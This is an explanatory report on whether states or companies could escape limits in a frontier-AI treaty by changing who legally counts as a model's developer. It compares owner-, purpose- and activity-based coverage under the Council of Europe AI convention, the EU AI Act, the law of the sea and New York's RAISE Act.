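# Re-labelling who develops an AI model to gain a treaty exemption

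## How frontier AI models are made and how a treaty would bind their makers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Private companies build most of the well-known ones, while governments fund some of the work, buy the results and sometimes run their own projects. Politicians, researchers and company heads have proposed international limits on such models. Negotiators must decide whose models a limit covers. They may treat government projects and private companies alike, or limit one group and exempt the other. If they exempt one group, the rules for a model depend on the legal identity of its developer.

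A hypothetical company with a few hundred employees designs a large language model. It owns few chips, so it rents 20,000 from a cloud provider whose data centre is in another country. Private investors provide two thirds of the money and a government research grant covers the rest. After training, the company sells access to the public, and its home country's defence ministry runs a copy on its own computers to sort intelligence reports. Under a treaty that limits private developers and exempts governments, it is unclear whether the model's developer counts as private or governmental, because the company did the work but the state paid for part of it and uses the result. A contract signed the day before training began could have made the ministry the formal owner, even with the same engineers and chips.

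Can a state or a company escape a treaty's limits by changing who counts as the developer, while the people, chips, code and aims stay largely the same? If that is easy to do, should a treaty's coverage depend on the owner at all?

### What goes into a frontier model

Training uses chips, money, labour, code and data to produce a file of numbers called the model's parameters, or weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Legal title to the weights is therefore separate from possession. In the example, the company holds the title and the ministry holds a copy under licence.

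| Input | Who holds it in the example | Who could hold it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, the specialised processors that do the calculating | The cloud provider owns them and the company rents them | A state computing centre, or a ministry that buys machines and lends them out |
| Money for chips, power and salaries | Private investors and a public grant | A defence budget, a sovereign wealth fund or a foreign parent company |
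| Staff | The company employs them | A university, a national laboratory, or a contractor that seconds them to a ministry |
| Code and data | The company wrote most of the code, licensed some data from publishers and collected the rest from the web | A ministry with classified data, or outside programmers who publish their code for free |
| Legal title to the weights | The company | The ministry, the investors, or a new company that exists only to hold them |

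Who counts as this model's developer depends on the legal test. The company is the developer if the test is who employs the engineers or who provides most of the funding. If any public money makes a project a state project, the government's grant is enough. A test based on use gives no single answer, because the public and the ministry use the same weights. Whoever drafts the definition chooses which of these facts makes someone "the developer".

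The inputs also differ in how easily they change hands. A company can transfer legal ownership of the weights with a signature. Several hundred engineers can change employer on paper almost as fast, though moving them to a different workplace under different managers takes much longer. A data centre takes years to build. So a definition based only on legal ownership of the weights is the easiest to satisfy without changing anything about the work.

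### Training runs and FLOP

A training run is the computation that sets a model's parameters. The parameters start as more or less random numbers. The training software feeds the model a batch of text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a word ("tokens"). The software compares those probabilities with the actual text to measure the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch. This stage, called pretraining, can run through trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards successful attempts.

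Engineers count the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. For pretraining there is a common rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. If the company in the example trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the run takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If each rented chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 20,000 chips would finish the run in about 87 days.

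Lawmakers already use FLOP to regulate AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties. The measure is useful to regulators because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an inspector who knows the number of chips and the days of use can roughly check it afterwards. The figure also doesn't depend on who owns the developer, so ownership by a government ministry wouldn't change it.

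FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, though, and is only a rough guide to the model's ability. Better algorithms and data get more out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year. The count also depends on what is included in the training run. A company that uses a lot of computation for reinforcement learning, or has an older model write training text for a new one, will report a much smaller number if the rule covers only pretraining. A treaty would need to settle these points whatever its rules on ownership.

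### How a treaty reaches a private company

A treaty is an agreement between states, and a state that has accepted its obligations is a Party. Companies do not normally become Parties, and most treaties place no duty on them directly. Instead, the state ratifies the treaty, then uses an existing law or passes a new one to impose the limit on the people and firms under its jurisdiction, and its regulators and courts enforce that law. If the state fails to do this, the other Parties have a complaint against the state and generally none against the company. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars the state from using its own law as an excuse for the failure.

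The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. Each Party undertakes never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons itself. Under Article VII, it must also prohibit people and companies on its territory, or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids a Party to do. It must enforce this prohibition with criminal law that also applies to its nationals abroad. The convention therefore covers private factories as well as government laboratories.

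An AI treaty could limit the training done by a Party's own ministries, require the Party to hold its companies to that limit, or do both. If it bound only ministries, companies would be free of the limit, and vice versa. Moving a project between the state and a private company would then change whether the limit applied to it.

Jurisdiction is a further complication, because in the example one state has authority over the company and another over the data centre with the chips. If only the company's home state has ratified the treaty, it can still forbid the company to train the model, but it has no inspectors in the foreign data centre. If only the data centre's host state has ratified, it can order the cloud provider to stop, but the company can look for chips elsewhere.

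States can bind a developer quickly when they want to. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, the Trump administration applied export controls in June 2026 to Fable and Mythos, two models made by the US company Anthropic, and so forced their removal from public access. The think tank called this use of export controls unprecedented. No treaty required the controls, and because they were applied to a private company, they don't indicate how a government would apply a limit to itself.

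### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to limit how capable an AI model may be. The Council of Europe's convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the draft agreement on superintelligence by Aaron Scher and others is a proposal from researchers. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is for talks and does not limit what models can do. On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

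What the United States has instead is a voluntary text for companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI in general. Most other writers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

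1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking of outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

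The accord addresses only companies. Its fourth layer relies on a board of directors, which a ministry or a military laboratory does not have. The inputs to a model can come from different companies. Nvidia, which signed the accord, mainly makes the chips on which other companies train their models.

The accord created no new legal duties for its signatories. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the accord was only "a start". Developers don't need an exemption from the accord because no court can enforce it. But the text allows for later laws or regulations, and a law that copied its wording would bind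 companies but not cover the state's own projects.

Three further proposals came out on a single day, 30 November 2026.

Amodei addressed both governments and companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a proposed national law on frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without human involvement), and a managed pace for the whole field. He had set out the international part of the plan in an essay earlier that autumn, where he urged the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

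Amodei also listed steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for a law. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

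Amodei writes in an essay that Anthropic has long favoured risk assessments for "commercially released models". That wording would not cover a model that a company builds for a ministry and never sells. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A government could use the same reasoning to keep its own projects out of a treaty.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, directed their proposal mainly at other companies. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits among themselves. The proposal's two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), are "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of sufficient safeguards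 before developers pass each successive capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Lower scores mean better prediction. Like a FLOP count, perplexity does not depend on who owns the model.

Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, seems too quick to conclude that the principles amount to no limits at all. A limit that rises over time still constrains a developer today if someone else decides when to raise it, but the two principles do not specify who that is. An agreement among companies would also not cover a model that a state trained in its own laboratory, even though Altman and Brockman acknowledge in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

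The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI systems. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. The MP Liam Byrne published the transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

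*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails for the "Manchester Compact" that Burnham wants to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The main commitment would fall on states, but Burnham separately asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Two of the guardrails depend on who counts as a developer. In ordinary speech, the word includes a defence ministry that trains its own model, and the G20 governments would have to decide whether the compact uses it in that sense.

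## Exemptions drawn by owner, by purpose and by activity

Whether the word "developer" includes a defence ministry matters only if a treaty's coverage depends on who the developer is. Drafters can also tie coverage to what a model is for, or to what someone did to make it. That gives them three kinds of line:

- An owner-based exemption frees a model or project from treaty limits because of who owns, runs or sponsors it.
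- A purpose-based exemption frees a model or project because of what it is for, such as national defence, whoever owns it.
- Activity-based coverage depends on what a developer does, such as a training run above a stated size, whoever the developer is.

A rule based on ownership can limit private developers and exempt state projects, or it can limit state bodies and leave private developers with few or no limits. The White House accord takes the first form, though it is voluntary.

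Each line rewards a different change of label.

| Rule | Fact that decides the outcome | Change that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private-only rule | The developer is a private body | A company gets a government to own or sponsor its project |
| State-only rule | The developer is a state body | A ministry moves its project into a nominally private firm, which is private in legal form but does the state's work |
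| Purpose-based exemption | The model serves an exempt purpose | The developer declares a defence or security purpose |
| Activity-based coverage | The developer carries out the listed activity | No change of owner or purpose helps, so the developer must alter the activity or how it counts it |

Drafters can combine these tests with "or" or with "and", which affects how much a developer must change to qualify. If a treaty exempts projects that are state-owned or serve defence, a developer whose project meets neither test needs to change only its owner or its purpose. If the treaty requires both, the developer has to change both.

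### Article 3 of the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty requires Parties to keep AI activities, from a system's design to its retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its scope clause, Article 3, is still the best available example of how negotiators distinguish states from companies in an AI treaty.

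Article 3(1)(a) requires each Party to apply the convention to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires the Party only to "address risks and impacts". The Party must declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend the declaration at any time.

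The duty to address risks from private actors is binding, but Parties have wide latitude in how they meet it. The Council of Europe (2024) accepts administrative and even voluntary measures in its Explanatory Report, which guides interpretation of the treaty but does not settle its meaning. Babická and Giacomin object in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that neither the treaty nor the report explains what "other appropriate measures" are. For a Party that chooses such measures, Article 3(1) works much like a rule that covers only state activity.

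A ministry that found the full obligations inconvenient would therefore have a reason to hand its AI work to a company. The words "acting on their behalf" are meant to prevent this. According to the Explanatory Report, they cover activities that a public authority delegates to a private actor or directs it to carry out, including through contracts and public procurement. The drafters also understood "public authority" to include a private person who exercises official powers.

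Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares these words with the general rules on when a state is responsible for someone else's conduct. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out these rules in 2001. They attribute a private entity's conduct to the state if national law gives the entity governmental authority and it acts in that capacity, or if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Stoyanova notes that the convention and the report don't use the same terms as these rules, and that the meaning of "acting on behalf" could become contentious.

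If a ministry commissions a company to build and run a model that decides benefit claims, the convention applies in full. It is much less clear how it applies if the company trains a general-purpose model with its own money and sells the ministry a copy a year later. The ministry's use of the copy is an activity of a public authority, but it is hard to argue that the company trained the model on the ministry's behalf. A government that expected to need the model could wait to sign the contract until training had finished.

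The training run might fall outside the convention anyway. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Explanatory Report, a system that later becomes available must in principle comply, including in its design and development. But a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for further research could remain outside the convention, whether the laboratory belongs to a state or a company. An exclusion like this would defeat a treaty meant to limit what developers train.

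Under the convention, the obligations that apply to an activity depend on who carries it out. Its coverage is therefore not activity-based, even though the scope clause uses the term "activities" throughout.

### How the negotiators left companies to each Party

Stoyanova shows that the first public draft, of June 2022, applied to the design, development and application of AI systems whether the actors were public or private, and that a revised draft in early 2023 kept this rule. The draft of July 2023 dropped it.

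The Council of Europe keeps the states' negotiating positions confidential, so accounts of why this changed rely on leaks and interviews. According to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023), the United States had pushed from the first day to limit the treaty to public bodies, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. In mid-2023 the United States proposed an opt-in, under which the convention would cover AI activities "by or on behalf of the Party" and each Party could declare how much further the convention applied.

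The European Commission, the EU's executive, instead wanted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a Party chose to exempt them. This fitted the EU's own AI Act, which applies to both public and private providers.

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews about the talks, traces the American position to domestic law. Congress had not settled how to regulate private AI, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. US negotiators could accept rules for companies working for those agencies because Congress had already granted authority over them. The administration wanted to keep other companies out of the treaty because it lacked the domestic powers to apply the treaty to them. That is a more ordinary motive than hiding state projects in private firms, but the resulting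 text still gives states an incentive to hide projects that way.

By January 2024 the talks had stalled over whether the treaty should apply to private companies, and the United States and allies including Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening not to sign if it did, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, told the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that the drafting group settled the compromise on scope in the final stages, leaving the full committee no time for meaningful debate. She called the separate treatment of private companies "a significant loophole".

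Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in, which is mostly right. But a Party that does not opt in must still address risks from private actors by some means, declare which means it has chosen, and report on them to the other Parties within two years of joining. Under the proposal that Euractiv quoted, a Party that made no declaration would have had no duty regarding its companies.

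According to Hoxtell, US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then excuse themselves on security grounds. The Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to agree to this. The United States therefore wanted a treaty that applied only to states but had no security exemption, while the Commission wanted one that applied to both states and companies but exempted national security. The final text lets each Party decide how to treat private companies and also exempts national security.

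The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three from the Council's member states. The United States signed on the day the convention opened for signature but has not ratified it.

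Three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". A company that moved from Norway to Ukraine could therefore have different duties even if its ownership and work stayed the same.

### National security and defence in the convention

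Article 3 also contains two purpose-based exemptions. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that the activities respect international law and the Party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty, with no such condition. The drafters took that wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

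According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the security exemption applies whatever type of entity carries out the activity, so a company can benefit from it as easily as an intelligence agency. The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. A system with both security and civilian uses therefore stays under the convention for its civilian uses. Ordinary police work also stays under the convention unless national security is at stake.

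The wording of Article 3(2) is narrower than the blanket exemption Babická and Giacomin describe, but their worry is reasonable because each Party decides in the first instance what its security interests are. Ævarsdóttir's committee proposed replacing the clause with one that allowed restrictions only where activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence, and deleting Article 3(4). The adopted text kept both exemptions. A necessity test would at least have given other Parties a standard for challenging a doubtful claim.

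### The EU AI Act's exclusion by purpose

The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for military and security work, but it is already law. Under Article 2(3), the act does not apply to AI systems in so far as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers companies as well as ministries.

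The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a later compromise text added national security. While the act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* about a company that builds a military system before any ministry orders one. Under the adopted wording, that system is excluded if the company supplies it exclusively for military use, even without a contract or state ownership.

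ECNL's larger objection was that nobody can define in advance a technology that is exclusively for national security. It gave the example of Pegasus, the NSO Group's spyware, which was nominally a national security product but which its users allegedly also used, and abused, in law enforcement. The final text partly meets this objection because its exemption depends on how people supply and use a system, whereas the exemption in the drafts depended on how the system was "developed".

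According to Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a system that is used outside its excluded purpose comes under the act, even if the civilian, humanitarian or law enforcement use is only temporary. Whoever puts the system to that use must make sure it complies. A system that a provider markets for both excluded and civilian purposes is covered from the start, though a ministry's use of it for defence remains exempt.

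The word "exclusively" does not constrain a defence ministry that plans only to use a system itself, but a company that lives by selling access to the public would have to give up those customers to claim the exclusion for its system. The test is harder to satisfy through paperwork alone than one based on legal title.

EU law also places some limit on what a government can achieve by invoking security. ECNL cites *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about communications data in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security aim does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The ruling helps less with the AI Act than ECNL hoped, because the final act contains an express exclusion. A court could still examine whether a particular system really served only excluded purposes.

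### Whether the exclusion reaches general-purpose models

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model separately from the systems built on it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) quotes the Act's definition, under which such a model "displays significant generality" and can do many different kinds of work, however its provider brings it to market. A chatbot or an intelligence-sorting tool is a system, while the weights it runs on are the model. The model's provider has its own duties, and additional ones if the model is above the FLOP threshold.

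The exclusion for military and security purposes in Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models. The act's exclusion for scientific research, in Article 2(6), mentions both, so the legislators knew how to exclude a model when they meant to. Read literally, Article 2(3) exempts the ministry's intelligence tool but leaves the provider's duties for the model in place.

There are two arguments on the other side. First, Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the task, so a ministry could argue that inspecting a model made only for its intelligence service would interfere with those powers. Second, the duties for models apply only if the provider places the model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A ministry that trained a model in its own laboratory and kept it there might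 never supply it that way.

Under the most likely reading, the duties still apply to a model on public sale, even if soldiers also use it, but not to a model that a ministry trains and keeps for itself. A model that a company trains and sells only to a defence ministry is harder to classify, because the company has supplied it commercially but every system built on it has an excluded purpose.

Exemptions based on purpose have a more general problem with such models. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every system built on it inherits them, as Schwab and colleagues point out. Nobody has used the model at that stage, so the developer's plans are the only evidence of its purpose. Most existing rules nonetheless regulate use. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, none of which has a frontier developer, prohibitions concern what someone does with a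 system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

### A combined test from the law of the sea

Article 236 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bases an exemption on both owner and use. The convention's rules on protecting the marine environment do not apply to warships and naval auxiliaries, or to other vessels and aircraft that a state owns or operates and uses, "for the time being", only on government non-commercial service.

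State ownership alone does not exempt those other vessels. A state-owned tanker that carries oil for sale must follow the environmental rules. A ship chartered from a private company can also qualify for the exemption if a state operates it. The exemption lasts only as long as the qualifying use, so a government supply ship that takes on commercial cargo loses it.

Each state must still take measures to ensure that its exempt vessels act consistently with the convention, as far as is reasonable and practicable and without impairing their operations. An AI treaty could copy this duty, for instance by requiring a defence ministry to follow the treaty's safety rules where they do not interfere with its operations.

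The test itself is harder to adapt to AI models. A ship makes one voyage at a time, and under the same convention a warship carries external marks and has a commissioned officer in command, so other states can recognise it. A ministry and a company can run identical copies of a model at once, and nothing visible from outside distinguishes them. Drafters would have to decide whether "only on government service" applied to each copy or to all copies together. If it applied to each copy, the ministry's copy would always qualify, even while the company sold the same model to millions of people. If it applied to all copies together, a single public customer would end the exemption.

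### One model under every rule

The company in the earlier example trained its model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. It sells access to the public, and the defence ministry runs a copy to sort intelligence reports. Suppose the company, the ministry and the customers are all in one EU state where the Council of Europe convention is in force. The table compares three arrangements. In the first, the company holds legal title to the weights. In the second, a contract signed the day before training gives title to the ministry, but the company still sells access under licence. In the third, the ministry holds title and public sales never begin. All three arrangements use the same engineers and chips.

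| Rule | Company holds title | Ministry holds title, with public sales | Ministry holds title, no public sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-only rule, tested by title | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| State-only rule, tested by title | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Council of Europe convention | Public service covered because the EU extended the rules to companies; ministry's use outside | Public service probably covered as work on a public authority's behalf; ministry's use outside | Outside |
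| EU AI Act | Model and public service covered; ministry's system excluded | Same as with the company | Ministry's system excluded; model uncertain |
| Article 236 test, applied to all copies together | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Activity-based coverage above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The contract alone reverses the outcome under both owner-based rules. Under the convention, it changes only the legal basis for covering the public service. The effect is this limited only because the EU chose to apply the principles to companies. In a state that had chosen "other appropriate measures", the same contract could move the public service from the loose duty to the full one. Companies there would have a reason to avoid government contracts, the opposite of the incentive under a private-only rule.

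Under both the AI Act and the Article 236 test, the result is the same whether the company or the ministry owns the model, as long as the public can buy access. Changing the result would require ending public sales. The company would then lose most of its customers, while the ministry, which wanted the model for intelligence work, would lose almost nothing.

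## What re-labelling the developer means and when it pays

A contract that gives a ministry title to a company's model on the day before training can be entirely lawful. It can also be a fraud. Re-labelling means changing the developer's legal identity while leaving the work itself largely as it was. Suppose the company in the example is subject to a private-only rule on the size of training runs. The company wants to train a larger model than the rule allows, and it has four ways to do so:

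- It can avoid the rule lawfully. It transfers title to the ministry, publishes the contract and claims the exemption.
- It can evade the rule unlawfully by claiming the exemption without meeting its terms, for instance if a secret side agreement returns title to the company a month later.
- It can break the rule outright and conceal the breach, by training in an undeclared data centre and claiming no exemption at all.
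- It can reorganise for real. The ministry takes over the project, appoints its managers and decides what they train and who may use the result.

Tax lawyers usually count concealment as a kind of evasion, but inspectors would need different evidence for it than for other kinds of evasion. Records of chips and electricity could reveal a hidden training run, while only documents or a witness could expose a side agreement. If the company has avoided the rule lawfully, inspectors have nothing to uncover, and other Parties could only dispute what the exemption means or try to renegotiate it.

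Avoidance and evasion are both forms of re-labelling. A concealed run does not change the label, and a real reorganisation changes much more than the label.

### Conduct between avoidance and evasion

It is often unclear whether an arrangement is lawful. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, credits the law professor Leo Katz with the word "avoision" for cases that could be either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the word to the EU's AI Act and define it more narrowly. They include only conduct that meets three criteria:

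1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs contrary to the law's intent.
3. It is economically rational, for example because it costs less than compliance.

A published transfer of title would easily meet the first and third criteria. The second is harder to apply to a treaty with an exemption for states. If the Parties exempted state projects because each wanted to keep its own, a state that buys a company's project may be doing what they intended. If they exempted state projects only because they expected these to be few and small, the purchase defeats their purpose. Yew and colleagues could look for the AI Act's purpose in its recitals, but a treaty whose preamble did not explain the exemption would leave both readings open.

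Yew and colleagues sort avoision into three tiers by how much of the law a firm escapes. In the top tier, a firm places its activity outside the act's scope. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers altered seeds with radiation and chemicals instead, which gave similar crops that the rules did not cover. In the middle tier, a firm stays within the scope but fits itself into an exemption. In the lowest tier, it accepts regulation but moves into a less burdensome category. Chrysler did this when it designed a 2001 model to count as a light truck, because light trucks faced looser environmental requirements than passenger cars.

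Changing who owns a model would belong to the middle tier under most private-only rules. In that tier, Yew and colleagues study exemptions for scientific research and open-source software but not for states, though part of their analysis still applies. They describe how a company could exempt work from the act by classifying it as research, while knowing that some of the results would probably "leak" into its commercial products. A company could do the same with a state project, since engineers who trained an exempt model for a ministry would use what they had learned in the company's next product.

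Their paper is a set of hypotheses, however. They found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act, which was still new, and relied mostly on precedents from other fields. Even if no cases emerged under the act, companies might still exploit a treaty's exemption, because they could have more to gain from it. The act mainly makes AI more expensive to develop. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 in compliance costs for some systems, and overhead of up to 17% of development costs. A treaty could forbid a training run outright, in which case an exemption would be worth as much to the company as the model it could not otherwise train.

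### How existing laws pick out the developer

What a company must change depends on how the law identifies the developer. The AI Act places most duties on the "provider". As Yew and colleagues summarise the definition, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A ministry that commissioned a system and ran it under its own name could therefore be the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code. This makes branding important, and branding is easy to change. A change of brand usually only moves the duties to someone else under the AI Act, because public bodies can be providers too. The same change could end the duties under a treaty that used this definition but covered only private developers.

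New York has tried two other definitions in its RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models. The bill for the original act, as the New York State Senate published it, defined a "large developer" mainly by how much it had spent on computation for training. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient became the large developer and took on the duties. A company that sold its model to an agency and took a licence back would probably have remained the developer, because it would have kept some of those rights.

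The clause also mattered for universities, which the bill exempted for academic research. The National Law Review described them as exempt only if they did not later transfer the rights to commercial entities. The clause instead imposed the duties on whoever received the rights. Either way, a company could not have escaped the act by having a university train a model and then buying it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it before it took effect. The new version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies from January 2027. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The definitions no longer contain a clause on transferred rights. A company that trains such a model and then sells it remains a frontier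 developer, because the sale does not change who trained it.

That rules out re-labelling after the training run but not before it. The amended act defines a "person" by a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", so a ministry does not appear to be one. The act also exempts by name Empire AI, a research consortium that New York State backs. Suppose a federal agency formally conducts the run with engineers on loan from their employer, and a new company then licenses the finished model and sells access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only license, host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers. On a literal reading, nobody in this arrangement would be a frontier developer. A court might disagree, for instance by finding that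 the engineers' employer had trained the model, or that the employer and the new company were acting "in concert".

The amended act is better at covering companies that split themselves up. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a revenue threshold of $500 million a year replaced the old test based on computation. The threshold counts the revenue of every affiliate, which is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a large company cannot escape these duties by training through a small subsidiary. But because an affiliate must be a "person", the definition does not readily extend to a government that controls the company.

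Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. They can still make a paper sale, but the renewal notifies the regulator of it.

### From customer to owner in five steps

The company in the example could gradually become a state project through the following steps, each adding to the ones before it. The same engineers use the same chips throughout.

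1. The defence ministry becomes a customer and runs a copy of the model.
2. Title to the weights passes to a government agency, which immediately licenses them back to the company.
3. The company seconds its engineers to the ministry. They keep their desks, their managers and their pay.
4. The state buys 51% of the company's shares.
5. The state takes over the rest, puts its own officials in charge and ends commercial use.

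| After step | Who holds title | Whom the engineers formally serve | Who owns most of the company | Who decides what to train | Can the public buy access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company | Company | Private investors | Company's managers | Yes |
| 2 | Agency | Company | Private investors | Company's managers | Yes |
| 3 | Agency | Ministry | Private investors | Company's managers | Yes |
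| 4 | Agency | Ministry | State | Company's managers, unless the state uses its votes | Yes |
| 5 | State | State | State | Ministry's officials | No |

A treaty that exempted any project with a government contract would exempt the company at step 1, when nothing about its work has changed. A treaty that based the exemption on legal title would exempt it at step 2, and one that based it on formal employment would do so at step 3. At both of these steps the same managers still choose what to train, and the company still keeps the profits and bears the losses, so through step 3 it has only re-labelled the project.

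Step 4 is harder to classify. A majority shareholder can normally replace the board, and a state that does so and sets the company's research plan has taken real control. If the state buys the shares but leaves the managers alone, little changes except who receives the dividends. The share register looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know who approved the last training run and whether the state had ever overruled the managers.

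By step 5 the change is plainly real, because the ministry decides what to train, the aims have shifted from sales to defence, and private investors no longer have a stake. The best place to draw the line is therefore where the state starts making the decisions, which may happen at any time after it buys control.

Even at step 5, the engineers, chips, code and number of operations in a training run are the same as at step 1. If the treaty exists because models above a certain capability are dangerous whoever trains them, a real reorganisation can defeat its purpose as thoroughly as one on paper. The exemption makes sense if the treaty exists because the Parties distrust companies with commercial motives, since step 5 removes the motive.

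Under a state-only rule, a government would do the reverse and re-label a state developer as private. It could sell 51% of a national laboratory to private investors, move the staff to a private payroll or assign title to a company, while its officials still chose what to train. Control would pass to the private owners only when officials stopped making those choices.

### Why any line attracts re-labelling

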